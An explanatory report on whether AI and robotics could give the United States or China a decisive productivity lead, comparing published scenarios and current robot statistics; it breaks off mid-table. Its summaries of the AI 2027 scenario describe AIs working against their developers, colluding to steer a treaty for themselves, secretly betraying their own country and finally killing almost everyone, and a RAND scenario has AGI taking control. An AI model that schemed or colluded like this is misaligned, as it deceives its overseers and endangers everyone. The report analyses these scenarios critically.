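# A decisive AI or robotics productivity lead and the rivalry between the United States and China

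## What is a decisive productivity lead?

A decisive productivity lead is an advantage in production so large that the country holding it could impose its will on its rivals. No country has one. Analysts discuss the idea because AI and robots may do most of the work people now do, and because a factory can build a robot in far less time than it takes to raise and train a person. If machines supplied the labour and also built more machines, a country might multiply its output faster than any country has before, and a rival that started a little later might never catch up. Either the United States or China could end up ahead, and they are the obvious candidates because they are the two largest economies and the two leading developers of AI.

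People disagree about how likely this is, partly because they may mean quite different things by a "lead."

### Productivity and output

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics, defines productivity as the ratio between the volume of output and the volume of inputs. A farm becomes more productive when it grows more wheat with the same land, tractors and workers, but not when it grows more just by buying the field next door.

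The usual measure of a whole country's productivity is labour productivity, which the OECD calculates as gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) per hour worked. The OECD (2019) notes that this depends to a large degree on machinery and other inputs, and on technical efficiency and organisation, so it does not measure only how good the workers are. A labourer who is given an excavator, for example, produces far more per hour without working harder.

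This oddity is most extreme with robots. A factory with 10,000 robots and five technicians has a very high output per worker. A workshop with 2,000 of the same robots and one technician has the same output per worker but produces only a fifth as much. To compare the power of states, we therefore also need to know how much each country produces in total and how quickly it could produce more. An invented example shows how a country can lead on one of these three measures but not the others.

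| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 million | 400 million |
| Output per worker | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Total output | $15 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Part of it from automated factories that double every year | $2 trillion | none |
| Total output two years later | $21 trillion | $20 trillion |

Country A starts with three times B's output per worker and a smaller economy. It overtakes B within two years only because its automated factories, a small part of its economy, can double their output twice (from $2 trillion to $4 trillion to $8 trillion) while nothing else in either economy grows. That ability doesn't depend on high output per worker. If B had the automated factories instead, it would produce $26 trillion after two years, compared with A's $15 trillion.

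Statistics offices publish the first two quantities every year. Output that can expand quickly has no standard measure, and the closest proposal covers only computing power. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking both how much AI work a country's computers can sustain and its "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when the capacity is running. They want both numbers because a country whose computing is spread among many private owners might get little use from it in a crisis, even if the total is large. GDP is a similarly poor guide to how many physical goods a country could produce in a crisis, because it includes things like apartment rents and legal fees, which can't be converted into ships.

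### Leads in models, in robots and in production

A country leads in AI models when its best systems can do things that its rival's cannot. It leads in robots at work when it has more machines running. For factories, the relevant figure is the robot stock, meaning the number of industrial robots in operation, not the number installed in the past year. A country leads in total production when it produces more goods and services, whether people or machines make them.

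Commentary easily shifts from one of these to another, usually from models to production. They are related, since better models could in time lead to better robots, and both could raise output. But each step takes time and can fail. A country might have the best software but few machines for it to control, or millions of robots that repeat one fixed movement because their software is poor. A lead in models may also be uneven. Pruet and colleagues describe the possibility of "spiky" AI, with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity and ordinary ones elsewhere.

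Practitioners worry most about adoption. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, and many thought the decisive factor would be whether armed forces and institutions could absorb AI into the way they work. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an institution that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Factories had the same trouble with electricity, which they at first used simply to replace a central source of mechanical power.

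Geography could also give one country the best AI and another the most output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an exploratory essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which American companies build the most capable systems and sell their services abroad. The AI then directs German workers in using German factories to make new kinds of robot. Since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, most of the new production would be too, and each generation of robots would build the next in the same place. This scenario is a guess about the future, and Forethought holds it loosely.

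Two terms for future AI come up constantly in this debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that performs about as well as people across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Definitions of AGI differ, and it matters here whether they include physical work. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that tests AI models, gives the common definition as a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of *cognitive* tasks. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) narrows that to most economically useful cognitive work. A system could meet either definition without being able to do physical work. Forethought's argument about runaway growth assumes that physical labour is automated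 as well. A forecast that AGI is a few years away therefore doesn't imply that factories will run themselves by then, unless the forecaster's definition includes physical labour. The oldest definition that METR cites, from 1997 writing on international security, covers both kinds of work, describing systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

### What makes an advantage decisive

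The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom was thinking mainly of a single AI project getting far ahead of the others. Forethought applies the term to countries. It adds that a country might gain such an advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, by outgrowing the rest of the world until it produced more than 99 percent of global output.

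This is an extreme standard. An ordinary economic lead brings higher incomes and some leverage in trade talks, and an ordinary military lead improves the odds in a war. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that even being much more powerful is not enough. The United States outclassed its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure, and in his judgement it failed in all three. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and still drive visitors away. The example is weak, as he half concedes, because no industrial power has much to gain there. His standard is also stricter than Bostrom's, because he asks whether the winner could impose its values at an acceptable moral cost, a condition that Bostrom's definition doesn't include. A state willing to do terrible things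 would need a smaller advantage than one that is not.

Bostrom's historical comparison is the American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. In the online reading group discussion *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one participant objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would hardly have crippled it. The United States did not try to use its monopoly to rule the world, which suggests that a country could hold a decisive advantage without using it.

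What counts as decisive also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry, observes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require far more than the ability to destroy. The second point is central to a rivalry between two nuclear powers, because each can already threaten the other with ruin but cannot give it orders.

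Writers who urge the United States to race for advanced AI tend to use softer phrases than Bostrom's. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, says superintelligence would provide a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Mateusz treats such phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, which seems hasty. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, followed by several decades of stalemate, which falls well short of world domination.

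In a sceptical note on the reading group's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A country would need a much smaller increase because it starts with a much larger share of the world economy. Forethought puts the American share of world GDP at about 25 percent, so if output elsewhere stayed the same, the United States would have to triple its own to match all other countries combined. A country with a sixth of world output would need a fivefold increase. These increases would be enormous by historical standards and would still give the country only half of world output, far short of 99 percent, but they are much less far-fetched than a 10,000-fold increase.

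### What people mean by a "Cold War"

The original Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1947 to 1991. More generally, a cold war is a rivalry that stops short of direct war. In the Brookings Institution's written debate *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China?* by Weiss, Jo and colleagues, Matthew Turpin defines it as political hostility across all domains short of open warfare, and says that the United States and China are already in one. When the phrase is applied to these two countries, it usually includes an arms competition, efforts to organize allies into blocs, and technology denial, which means trying to keep the rival from getting advanced products such as AI chips.

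Buzan (2026), in *A Third Cold War*, defines a cold war more tightly, as a situation in which great powers see their differences as worth fighting about but fear all-out war more than they fear defeat or want victory, because weapons of mass destruction rule out any rational prospect of winning. By this definition, a cold war lasts as long as neither side can win, and a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense would remove that condition by making victory possible for one side.

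Not everyone accepts the label. In the same Brookings debate, the political scientist Joseph Nye would accept it as a term for an intense and prolonged competition, but not as a comparison with the Soviet case. Buzan acknowledges that the Chinese government dislikes it. A commentary from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) argues that the whole dispute is unhelpful because one camp defines the term so narrowly that only the original Cold War could qualify, and the other so loosely that any contest between big countries would.

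The main difference from the Soviet case is trade. According to the think tank Defense Priorities (2024), the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to almost entirely separate economic blocs and traded little with each other. Nye put trade between the United States and China in the early 2020s at over half a trillion dollars a year. Former US ambassador McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Today's blocs are also looser. China is the largest trading partner of more than 120 countries, by Weiss and Jo's count, and Buzan argues that American tariffs on both allies and rivals in 2025 broke up the Western camp.

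Trade can narrow or widen a productivity lead. It carries the leader's products, and with them the leader's methods, to the rival. It also makes each side depend on chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers make, so either side can hurt the other's production by withholding the inputs it controls.

### The steps from a lead to dominance

For a productivity lead to become decisive, it must open and grow, the rival must fail to copy it, it must convert into power, and the rival must fail to stop the leader. Mateusz complains that arguments for racing usually skip these steps and go straight to the conclusion. They need to address three separate questions: whether some AI system could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, whether the United States could build it soon enough to matter, and whether racing would still be the best US option once China reacted.

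The lead opens only when one country gets better AI or more robots and then puts them to productive use. A record score on a test of AI models is not enough by itself.

*The lead grows over time.* This would not happen in ordinary times, because an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same percentage rate. The ratio widens only if the leader grows faster. The case for expecting that rests on superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as output does.

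For a productivity lead to be decisive, the rival must not copy it. Followers usually can, and copying is cheaper than inventing. Forethought cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers adopted and improved American companies' training techniques. But Bostrom argues that a follower that falls too far behind may no longer be able to absorb what the leader is doing.

*It converts into power.* Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, was built for commercial navigation but also brought distant countries within reach of European navies. But conversion takes time and can fail, as it did in Vietnam.

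*The rival fails to stop the leader.* A country that sees itself falling behind can withhold supplies, gather allies, sabotage data centres or, at the extreme, start a war while it still has a chance. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis, so its conclusions cover only the economics.

A chain of five steps like this can seem plausible at every step and still reach an unlikely conclusion. If each step has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held, the chance that all five hold is about 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

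A lead can still be dangerous if one of these steps fails. Mateusz considers a United States that would be sure to eventually win a war against China and its partners, but with sizable losses. That advantage would not be decisive, but it would still change every negotiation between the two countries. The steps also conflict with one another. To keep a rival from copying it, a leader has to restrict sales, guard its laboratories and hide its progress, which may convince the rival to act soon.

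## Which scenarios have analysts written down?

A scenario is a story about the future with enough detail for readers to check whether its parts fit together. The scenarios that deal most directly with AI and the balance between the United States and China come from RAND, a nonprofit public policy research organisation; CNAS; a team of forecasters around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo; and OpenAI. All four sources are American, so their descriptions of China's actions are American guesses.

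### One leader or several

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents RAND's eight scenarios, which combine two variables. The first is whether AGI development is centralised, with one actor well ahead of everyone else, or decentralised, with several racing closely. The second is the outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

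How centralised development becomes depends partly on technology and partly on policy. If AGI needs enormous amounts of computing power, few can afford to build it, and export controls on chips can reduce that number further. A method that needs less computing power, an openly released model or a successful theft would increase it again. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two variables influence each other, since rivalry between governments also affects who can build AGI. Their definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks, so robots appear in a scenario only where Pavel and colleagues add them.

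In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and China gains. AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, which leaves the United States and China as the only serious contenders. Each tries to keep research and resources from the other, but both fail and end up with AGI of about the same quality. China doesn't pull ahead, but it gains because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Both countries deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines along with AI cyber weapons, and tensions over Taiwan and the South China Sea mean that a misjudgement could start a war. They also compete to lock other countries into their own AGI. Neither will slow down for fear of giving the other an advantage, and they barely cooperate on safety. The scenario ends with the rivalry unresolved. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness about AGI development,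 and unofficial talks between experts, could make a misjudgement less likely.

"The New '90s" is named after the decade following the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. AI proves much better at finding security flaws in computer systems than at fixing them, so the US government judges wide access too dangerous and takes direct control of development, working closely with American companies. Together they mass-produce advanced chips and build huge data centres. Other countries get comparable AGI more than a year later and put it to use years later, perhaps because export controls denied China enough computing power or because tight security prevented theft. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and additive manufacturing (3D printing), which brings very fast growth and compounding military gains. China plays almost no part because it is too weak to mount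 a challenge, and Washington decides who gets access to AGI.

This outcome depends heavily on the assumptions that the United States relies far less on foreign suppliers than in the other scenarios, that its AGI stays under control, and that disruption at home does not weaken the government. The government's takeover, meant to stop AGI from spreading, also fits badly with companies large and small developing and deploying it in the new data centres.

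China wins outright in "Authoritarian Advantage". AGI suits authoritarian governments because it gives them near-perfect surveillance and honest advice, and because they can push through rapid change. China leads in putting AI to commercial use and benefits from its investment in industrial robots, and machines replace low-skilled labour. The United States, struggling with unemployment and unrest, brings factories home behind protectionist barriers, which slows its growth and annoys its allies. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the United States is pulling ahead, and China, fearing permanent inferiority, takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

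The other four scenarios focus less on the contest between the two countries. In them, a coalition of democracies shares the lead, AGI spreads to so many actors that states lose control, a treaty slows development while both powers cheat, or AGI systems take control themselves.

### Turning AGI into power

"The New '90s" gets from better AI to American primacy in a few sentences. Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, spends much more time on that step. He assumes that AGI exists or is about to, declines to predict when, and then applies what he calls "informed speculation" from the history of the rivalry and of international relations. There is no single plot. He sets out five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power:

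- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- a large-scale loss of control over AI
- political effects at home and abroad

He then describes four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and finally both have it.

His main finding is that getting AGI first would not automatically make either country dominant. The country would also have to use AGI for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might not always be possible. He also doubts that China is pursuing the same goal as the United States. He considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four. Beijing is giving AGI higher priority, he thinks, but the goal of AGI doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

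The phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. That would make it hard to carry out any strategy that depends on acting when a rival is on the verge of AGI. Stokes still wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

### A race measured in months

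The most detailed of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month, and theft comes early in the story. The team wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and with comments from more than 100 people.

In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and models about six months behind the American ones. China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and concentrates new chips at one enormous site beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The US President orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because China has isolated the site from outside networks.

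By August in *AI 2027*, AI is doing most of the AI research. OpenBrain's systems make research 25 times as fast as people could alone, and DeepCent's make it 10 times as fast. China is only two months behind, but the same gap matters more as progress speeds up. By September OpenBrain gets through a year's worth of algorithmic research every week, so two months equals more than eight years of research at the ordinary pace. A lead of a few weeks in this scenario might matter as much as the lead of over a year needed in "The New '90s".

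China is losing and wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats ignore its approaches. Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits at that decision.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps using its AI. China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" During 2028 both countries open special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and robots, and both build up new weapons. In 2029 they make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one meant to care about both nations. But the two AIs have arranged the deal to serve their own interests, and in 2030 their successor kills almost everyone.

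In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead for a few months to rebuild its AI in a form that people can check, then regains the lead because it has more computing power. By February 2028, American cyberattacks are also slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent. The new AI tells the President that he can hold back and let China overtake, race to crush China at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal, and he chooses to race.

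The deal comes anyway, in July. China's misaligned AI secretly betrays the country in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty gives both governments nearly everything they want, and both start replacing their chips with ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. Of the two governments, only Washington knows about the secret bargain. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work, describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

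American car factories build about a million cars a month. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that OpenBrain could buy a tenth of these factories and make perhaps 100,000 robots a month, one for each car given up. They then project a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, counting humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. In the race ending, production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028, from zones that would double their output in about a year even without outside trade.

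The authors concede that no industry has ever converted its assembly lines so quickly. They think it is plausible because almost a million superintelligent AIs would be phoning suppliers to press for deliveries and telling each worker which part to fit. The robot figures therefore depend entirely on superintelligence arriving first, and are of little use for predicting what would happen with only somewhat better AI.

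A commenter in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an online discussion of the scenario, thinks it puts too much emphasis on humanoid robots, given that billions of human workers already exist. This criticism is only partly fair, because in both endings people do much of the early building under AI direction, and many of the "robots" are fixed machine tools.

The team has since published its preferred scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China reach a verified agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. Even with that delay, they describe economic growth as "roughly doubling every year".

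### Computing power and customers

OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence & Investigations team, presents scenarios that cover only two years and contain no superintelligence. It bases them on computing capacity and on adoption, meaning how widely people, companies and governments use each country's AI.

In two of his four futures, one country leads in both. In "America's AI Century", the United States clears its infrastructure bottlenecks and widens its lead in models and in worldwide use. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", relief from export controls, technical breakthroughs and an American slowdown put China ahead in models, chips and adoption, including AI built into devices.

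The other two scenarios are mixed. In "The US Standard", American data-centre construction slows and China gains computing power, but Chinese models lag and American companies still win most customers through trust, innovation and alliances. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding computing power, while China wins a growing share of users through low prices, customised models and large-scale deployment.

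Brannen recommends watching China's progress on chips, each side's market share by country and region, and adoption at home. He concludes that the United States has a clear path to lasting leadership. OpenAI has a commercial interest in persuading the US government to remove obstacles to data centres, but the two mixed futures are still useful because they distinguish between having the most computing power and having the most users.

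### Who gets the factories?

The scenarios differ most on whether the country with the best AI also ends up producing the most goods.

| Scenario | Who leads, and in what | What the rival does | How it ends | Who leads in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues: Cold War 2 | Nobody; AGI is about equal | Each side races and withholds inputs | Tense parity | Rough economic parity |
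| Pavel and colleagues: The New '90s | United States, in AGI, by over a year | China cannot mount a challenge | American primacy | United States, because of its AGI |
| Pavel and colleagues: Authoritarian Advantage | China, in deployment and robots | United States turns to protection | American influence shrinks | China, whoever has the best models |
| Pavel and colleagues: Mushroom Cloud Computing | United States, in AI | China escalates, perhaps over Taiwan | Possible war | Left open |
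| CNAS | Either country, in AGI | Depends on the phase | Left open | Not automatically the AGI leader |
| *AI 2027*: race | United States, in AI, by two to three months | China steals a model, then seeks a pause | AI kills almost everyone | Both build robots at speed, then AI takes over |
| *AI 2027*: slowdown | United States, in AI | China races, then signs a treaty | A deal that secretly favours the United States | Both build robots at speed |
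| *AI Global Scenario-Planning*: one country leads in both | United States or China, in computing and adoption | Falls behind | Global AI leadership | Left open |
| *AI Global Scenario-Planning*: mixed futures | Different countries in computing and adoption | Competes for customers | The country with more users gains influence | Left open |

"The New '90s" and *AI 2027* both treat production as a result of better AI. In its assessment of China's position in August 2027, *AI 2027* lists centralised computing as the country's only advantage and gives no weight to its factories. The calculation of how many robots converted car plants could build covers only the United States. China has a larger car industry, so the same calculation would give it more robots if its AI were good enough to direct the work. If China were only two or three months behind, its AI might well be good enough.

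Among RAND's scenarios, "Authoritarian Advantage" comes closest to a split in which one country has the best AI models and the other has the factories, because China leads in deployment and robots and the story leaves open whose AI is best. Forethought's scenario, in which American AI directs German factories, describes a full split. An earlier RAND paper, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major AI advance but might do better at fitting existing technology into its workplaces and weapons. A separate RAND economic model of AGI competition also allows for a split, because it tracks gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware capacity separately.

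### How likely are they?

A scenario can show whether a chain of events is consistent and what would follow if its assumptions held, but not that they will hold. Each added detail also makes the whole story less probable, as with the five steps from a lead to dominance.

Pavel and colleagues deliberately chose their eight scenarios for high impact rather than likelihood, so the selection doesn't show how probable each one is either. They tested an earlier set in 26 interviews, mostly with AI specialists, and warn that the final eight may share the interviewees' blind spots. They justify favoring impact over likelihood by citing the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". This is a good reason to study unlikely futures, and RAND has since rehearsed some of them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on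 exercises in which participants face an AGI crisis, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Even the speed of AI progress over a few years is uncertain, since the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) finds stalling, slowing, steady and accelerating progress all plausible.

RAND, CNAS and OpenAI put no probabilities on their scenarios. A blogger who reposted *AI Global Scenario-Planning* with a commentary from China's strategic perspective gave a 40 percent chance to "China's AI+ World", 25 percent to "America's AI Century", 20 percent to Chinese leadership in everything and 15 percent to "The US Standard". These figures are one person's guesses, made without any method.

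Kokotajlo and colleagues give probabilities for individual milestones but not for their scenario as a whole. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. They had already pushed back their median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half in July 2025. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, one co-author gives that milestone a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The August forecasts all assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, and none of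 them predicts who wins.

In the same update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare the scenario with events and estimate that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in their story. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their predictions about China and security were less accurate.

| *AI 2027* on mid-2026 | Its authors' assessment in August 2026 |
|---|---|
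| China's best models are about six months behind | About four months on a combined index of benchmarks, probably more in reality |
| China has about 12 percent of AI computing power | Still a reasonable estimate, on thin data |
| China pools its AI companies' research and sends most new chips to one site | No sign of it |
| The leading American company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Not yet |

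This is a self-assessment, and the overall figure depends on which measures it includes. Still, a score of 70 to 90 percent on pace is impressive for a story that many readers took for science fiction. The incorrect forecast about China matters more for the rivalry, because the scenario's theft, sabotage and failed bargaining in 2027 all assume that the Chinese government has committed fully to AGI. That forecast's failure is consistent with Stokes's reading of Chinese policy. The robot figures can't be checked yet because the scenario puts them in 2028.

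## How far apart are the United States and China now?

China has many more robots at work than the United States and is adding them much faster. American factories still have more robots per worker, and American companies have better AI models and far more computing power. Some of the most striking figures in these comparisons are less reliable than they look.

### Industrial robots

The standard figures on factory robots come from *World Robotics*, an annual count published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. The 2026 edition covers 2025. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots that year. That was 59 percent of installations worldwide and about nine times the American total of almost 38,500. The American total was the country's third-highest on record and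 moved the United States past Japan into second place.

The gap in the robot stock is smaller because the stock reflects purchases over many years. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives 2,027,190 robots at work in China in 2024, or 43 percent of the world total. The United States had 393,700 (IFR, 2025), so China had about five times as many. IFR's announcement for 2025 gives a world total of 5 million but no national stocks. Adding each country's 2025 installations to its 2024 stock gives an upper limit, since it assumes that no robots were scrapped, of 2.38 million for China and about 432,000 for the United States. The ratio has probably risen to around five and a half.

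Part of this gap reflects the difference in size between the two countries' manufacturing sectors. Chinese electronics and electrical factories installed 96,400 robots in 2025, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), an account of the IFR report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. IFR's preliminary figure for the same industry in the United States was about 3,000, a ratio of more than thirty to one. In the car industry, China installed 78,900 robots and the United States 13,500, a ratio of about six to one.

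China's lead in using robots is larger than its lead in making them. Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55 percent, down from 57 percent the year before. Those domestic sales alone made up about a third of the world market. Foreign suppliers sold the other 159,000 or so, roughly four times as many robots as the United States installed. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that China's output of industrial robots still rose 28 percent in 2025, twice the growth rate of 2024.

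IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, when it expects robot installations worldwide to reach 806,000. This growth is much slower than the yearly doubling in some of the scenarios, and the forecasts would be far too low if AI suddenly made robots much more useful.

The count leaves out service robots, such as the wheeled carriers in warehouses. IFR follows the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable "manipulator" that moves along three or more axes. *Physical AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Amazon alone reports having one million robots in operation. That is more than twice the American stock of industrial robots, although Amazon has warehouses in many countries. The count also doesn't measure how much work the robots do, so an arm that welds around the clock counts the same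 as one that stands idle.

### Robots per worker

By robot density, however, the United States is ahead of China. It had 323 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025, which put it eighth in the world, while China had 193 and came 19th. *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), an article on IFR data from the Swedish trade site Evertiq, gives these figures and reports that China's density had risen 147 percent since 2020.

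The two rankings are compatible because in 2024 China had five times as many robots as the United States but more than nine times as many manufacturing workers. IFR puts that year's density at 166 for China and 307 for the United States. Dividing each country's stock by its density gives about 122 million manufacturing workers in China and just under 13 million in the United States.

Density also depends on an accurate count of workers. Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016* reported a Chinese density of 470 for 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan and far above the American 295. The figure for 2024 was only 166, because IFR had switched to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. IFR reports 17 percent growth for 2024, so the corrected figure for 2023 must have been about 142. The new data more than tripled the estimated workforce, and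 any article that still ranks China above the United States in density is using the old numbers.

The stock of robots and the number installed each year matter more to the rivalry than robot density, because total production matters more than production per head. The United States would need about 50 years to match China's stock at its own 2025 pace of installation. China would need about 4 million robots to match American density with its present workforce, a total it could reach in four or five years at its 2025 pace if none wore out. These are not forecasts, since both countries could speed up or slow down.

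The national average also hides how unevenly factories use robots. Carmakers accounted for more than a third of US robot installations in 2025, so many small manufacturers could have no robots even with a national density of 323.

### Humanoids

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, so in principle they can work in buildings and with tools that people already use. This is why they feature so heavily in scenarios about rapid automation. By contrast, most industrial robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines built for a single purpose, according to MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China.

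MERICS puts Chinese production at about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly 90 percent of the world total. That was less than 4 percent of the number of industrial robots China installed that year. In October 2026 an official at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said the country expected to make more than 100,000 humanoids that year (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). That would be nearly eight times MERICS's figure for 2025. The ministry had counted just over 40,000 by the end of June, so reaching 100,000 would take almost 60,000 more in the second half of the year.

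These counts are rough, but both show that China makes the great majority of humanoid robots. For the first half of 2026, the market research firm IDC estimated that China shipped more than 19,000 humanoids, or 77.9 percent of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body gave more than 40,000 and 97 percent for the same six months, as Liao (2026) reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. IDC's numbers imply that other countries shipped about 5,400 humanoids, and the industry body's imply about 1,200. The two sources may be using different definitions (a machine with two arms on a wheeled base might count in one tally and not in the other), but the figures are too far apart to measure the gap exactly.

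Humanoid shipments are a poor guide to how much work the robots do, because most are not yet used for practical tasks. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Interact Analysis that companies worldwide made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and put only about 10 percent of them to real-world use. That would be perhaps 2,000 robots, and the rest went mainly to research, data collection and entertainment. Wang adds that autonomous and commercially viable deployments remain limited.

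Chinese policy implies a similar proportion. The government aimed to have more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (2026). That is a tenth of the production the ministry later expected for the year. The goal is a minimum, so the real number could be higher, but it suggests that officials did not expect most of the robots to go straight into paid work.

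Limited ability is now a bigger obstacle for humanoid robots than price. A basic humanoid from the Chinese company EngineAI costs 180,000 yuan ($26,600) and can dance and box, according to Fortune (2026). Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the magazine that most humanoids are still for show and cope badly with messy, unpredictable places. Chibo Tang, a venture capitalist who invests in robotics, says companies can't mass-produce humanoids without demand, and demand stays low because the robots can do so little. In 2025 China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, with an average of around 90 robots each.

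Robots in training centres may still be useful, because they can produce data on physical movement. AI models learned language from an enormous supply of existing text, but nobody has a comparable archive of movements, so companies have to make one. Jamestown Foundation's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* describes a push in Beijing, Henan and Jiangsu in September 2025 to collect high-quality training data for humanoids. China's large early production will have been a good investment if a lack of data is the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle is something else, such as fragile hands or weak AI models, China will be left with many obsolete robots.

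MERICS (2026) finds that China's humanoid robot industry relies on AI chips and software from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, though Chinese substitutes are developing quickly. Jamestown Foundation names software, simulation and multimodal AI (models that handle images, language and other kinds of data together) as particular chokepoints. China leads in building robot bodies, but many of its robots depend on the United States for their most valuable component.

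### A scorecard for robotics

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit focused on technology competition, has tried to turn such evidence into an overall assessment. SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* compares the two countries' robotics for advanced manufacturing in five categories, using a scale from 1 (negligible or nascent) to 5 (state-of-the-art or dominant).

| Category | Ahead | SCSP's main reasons |
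|---|---|---|
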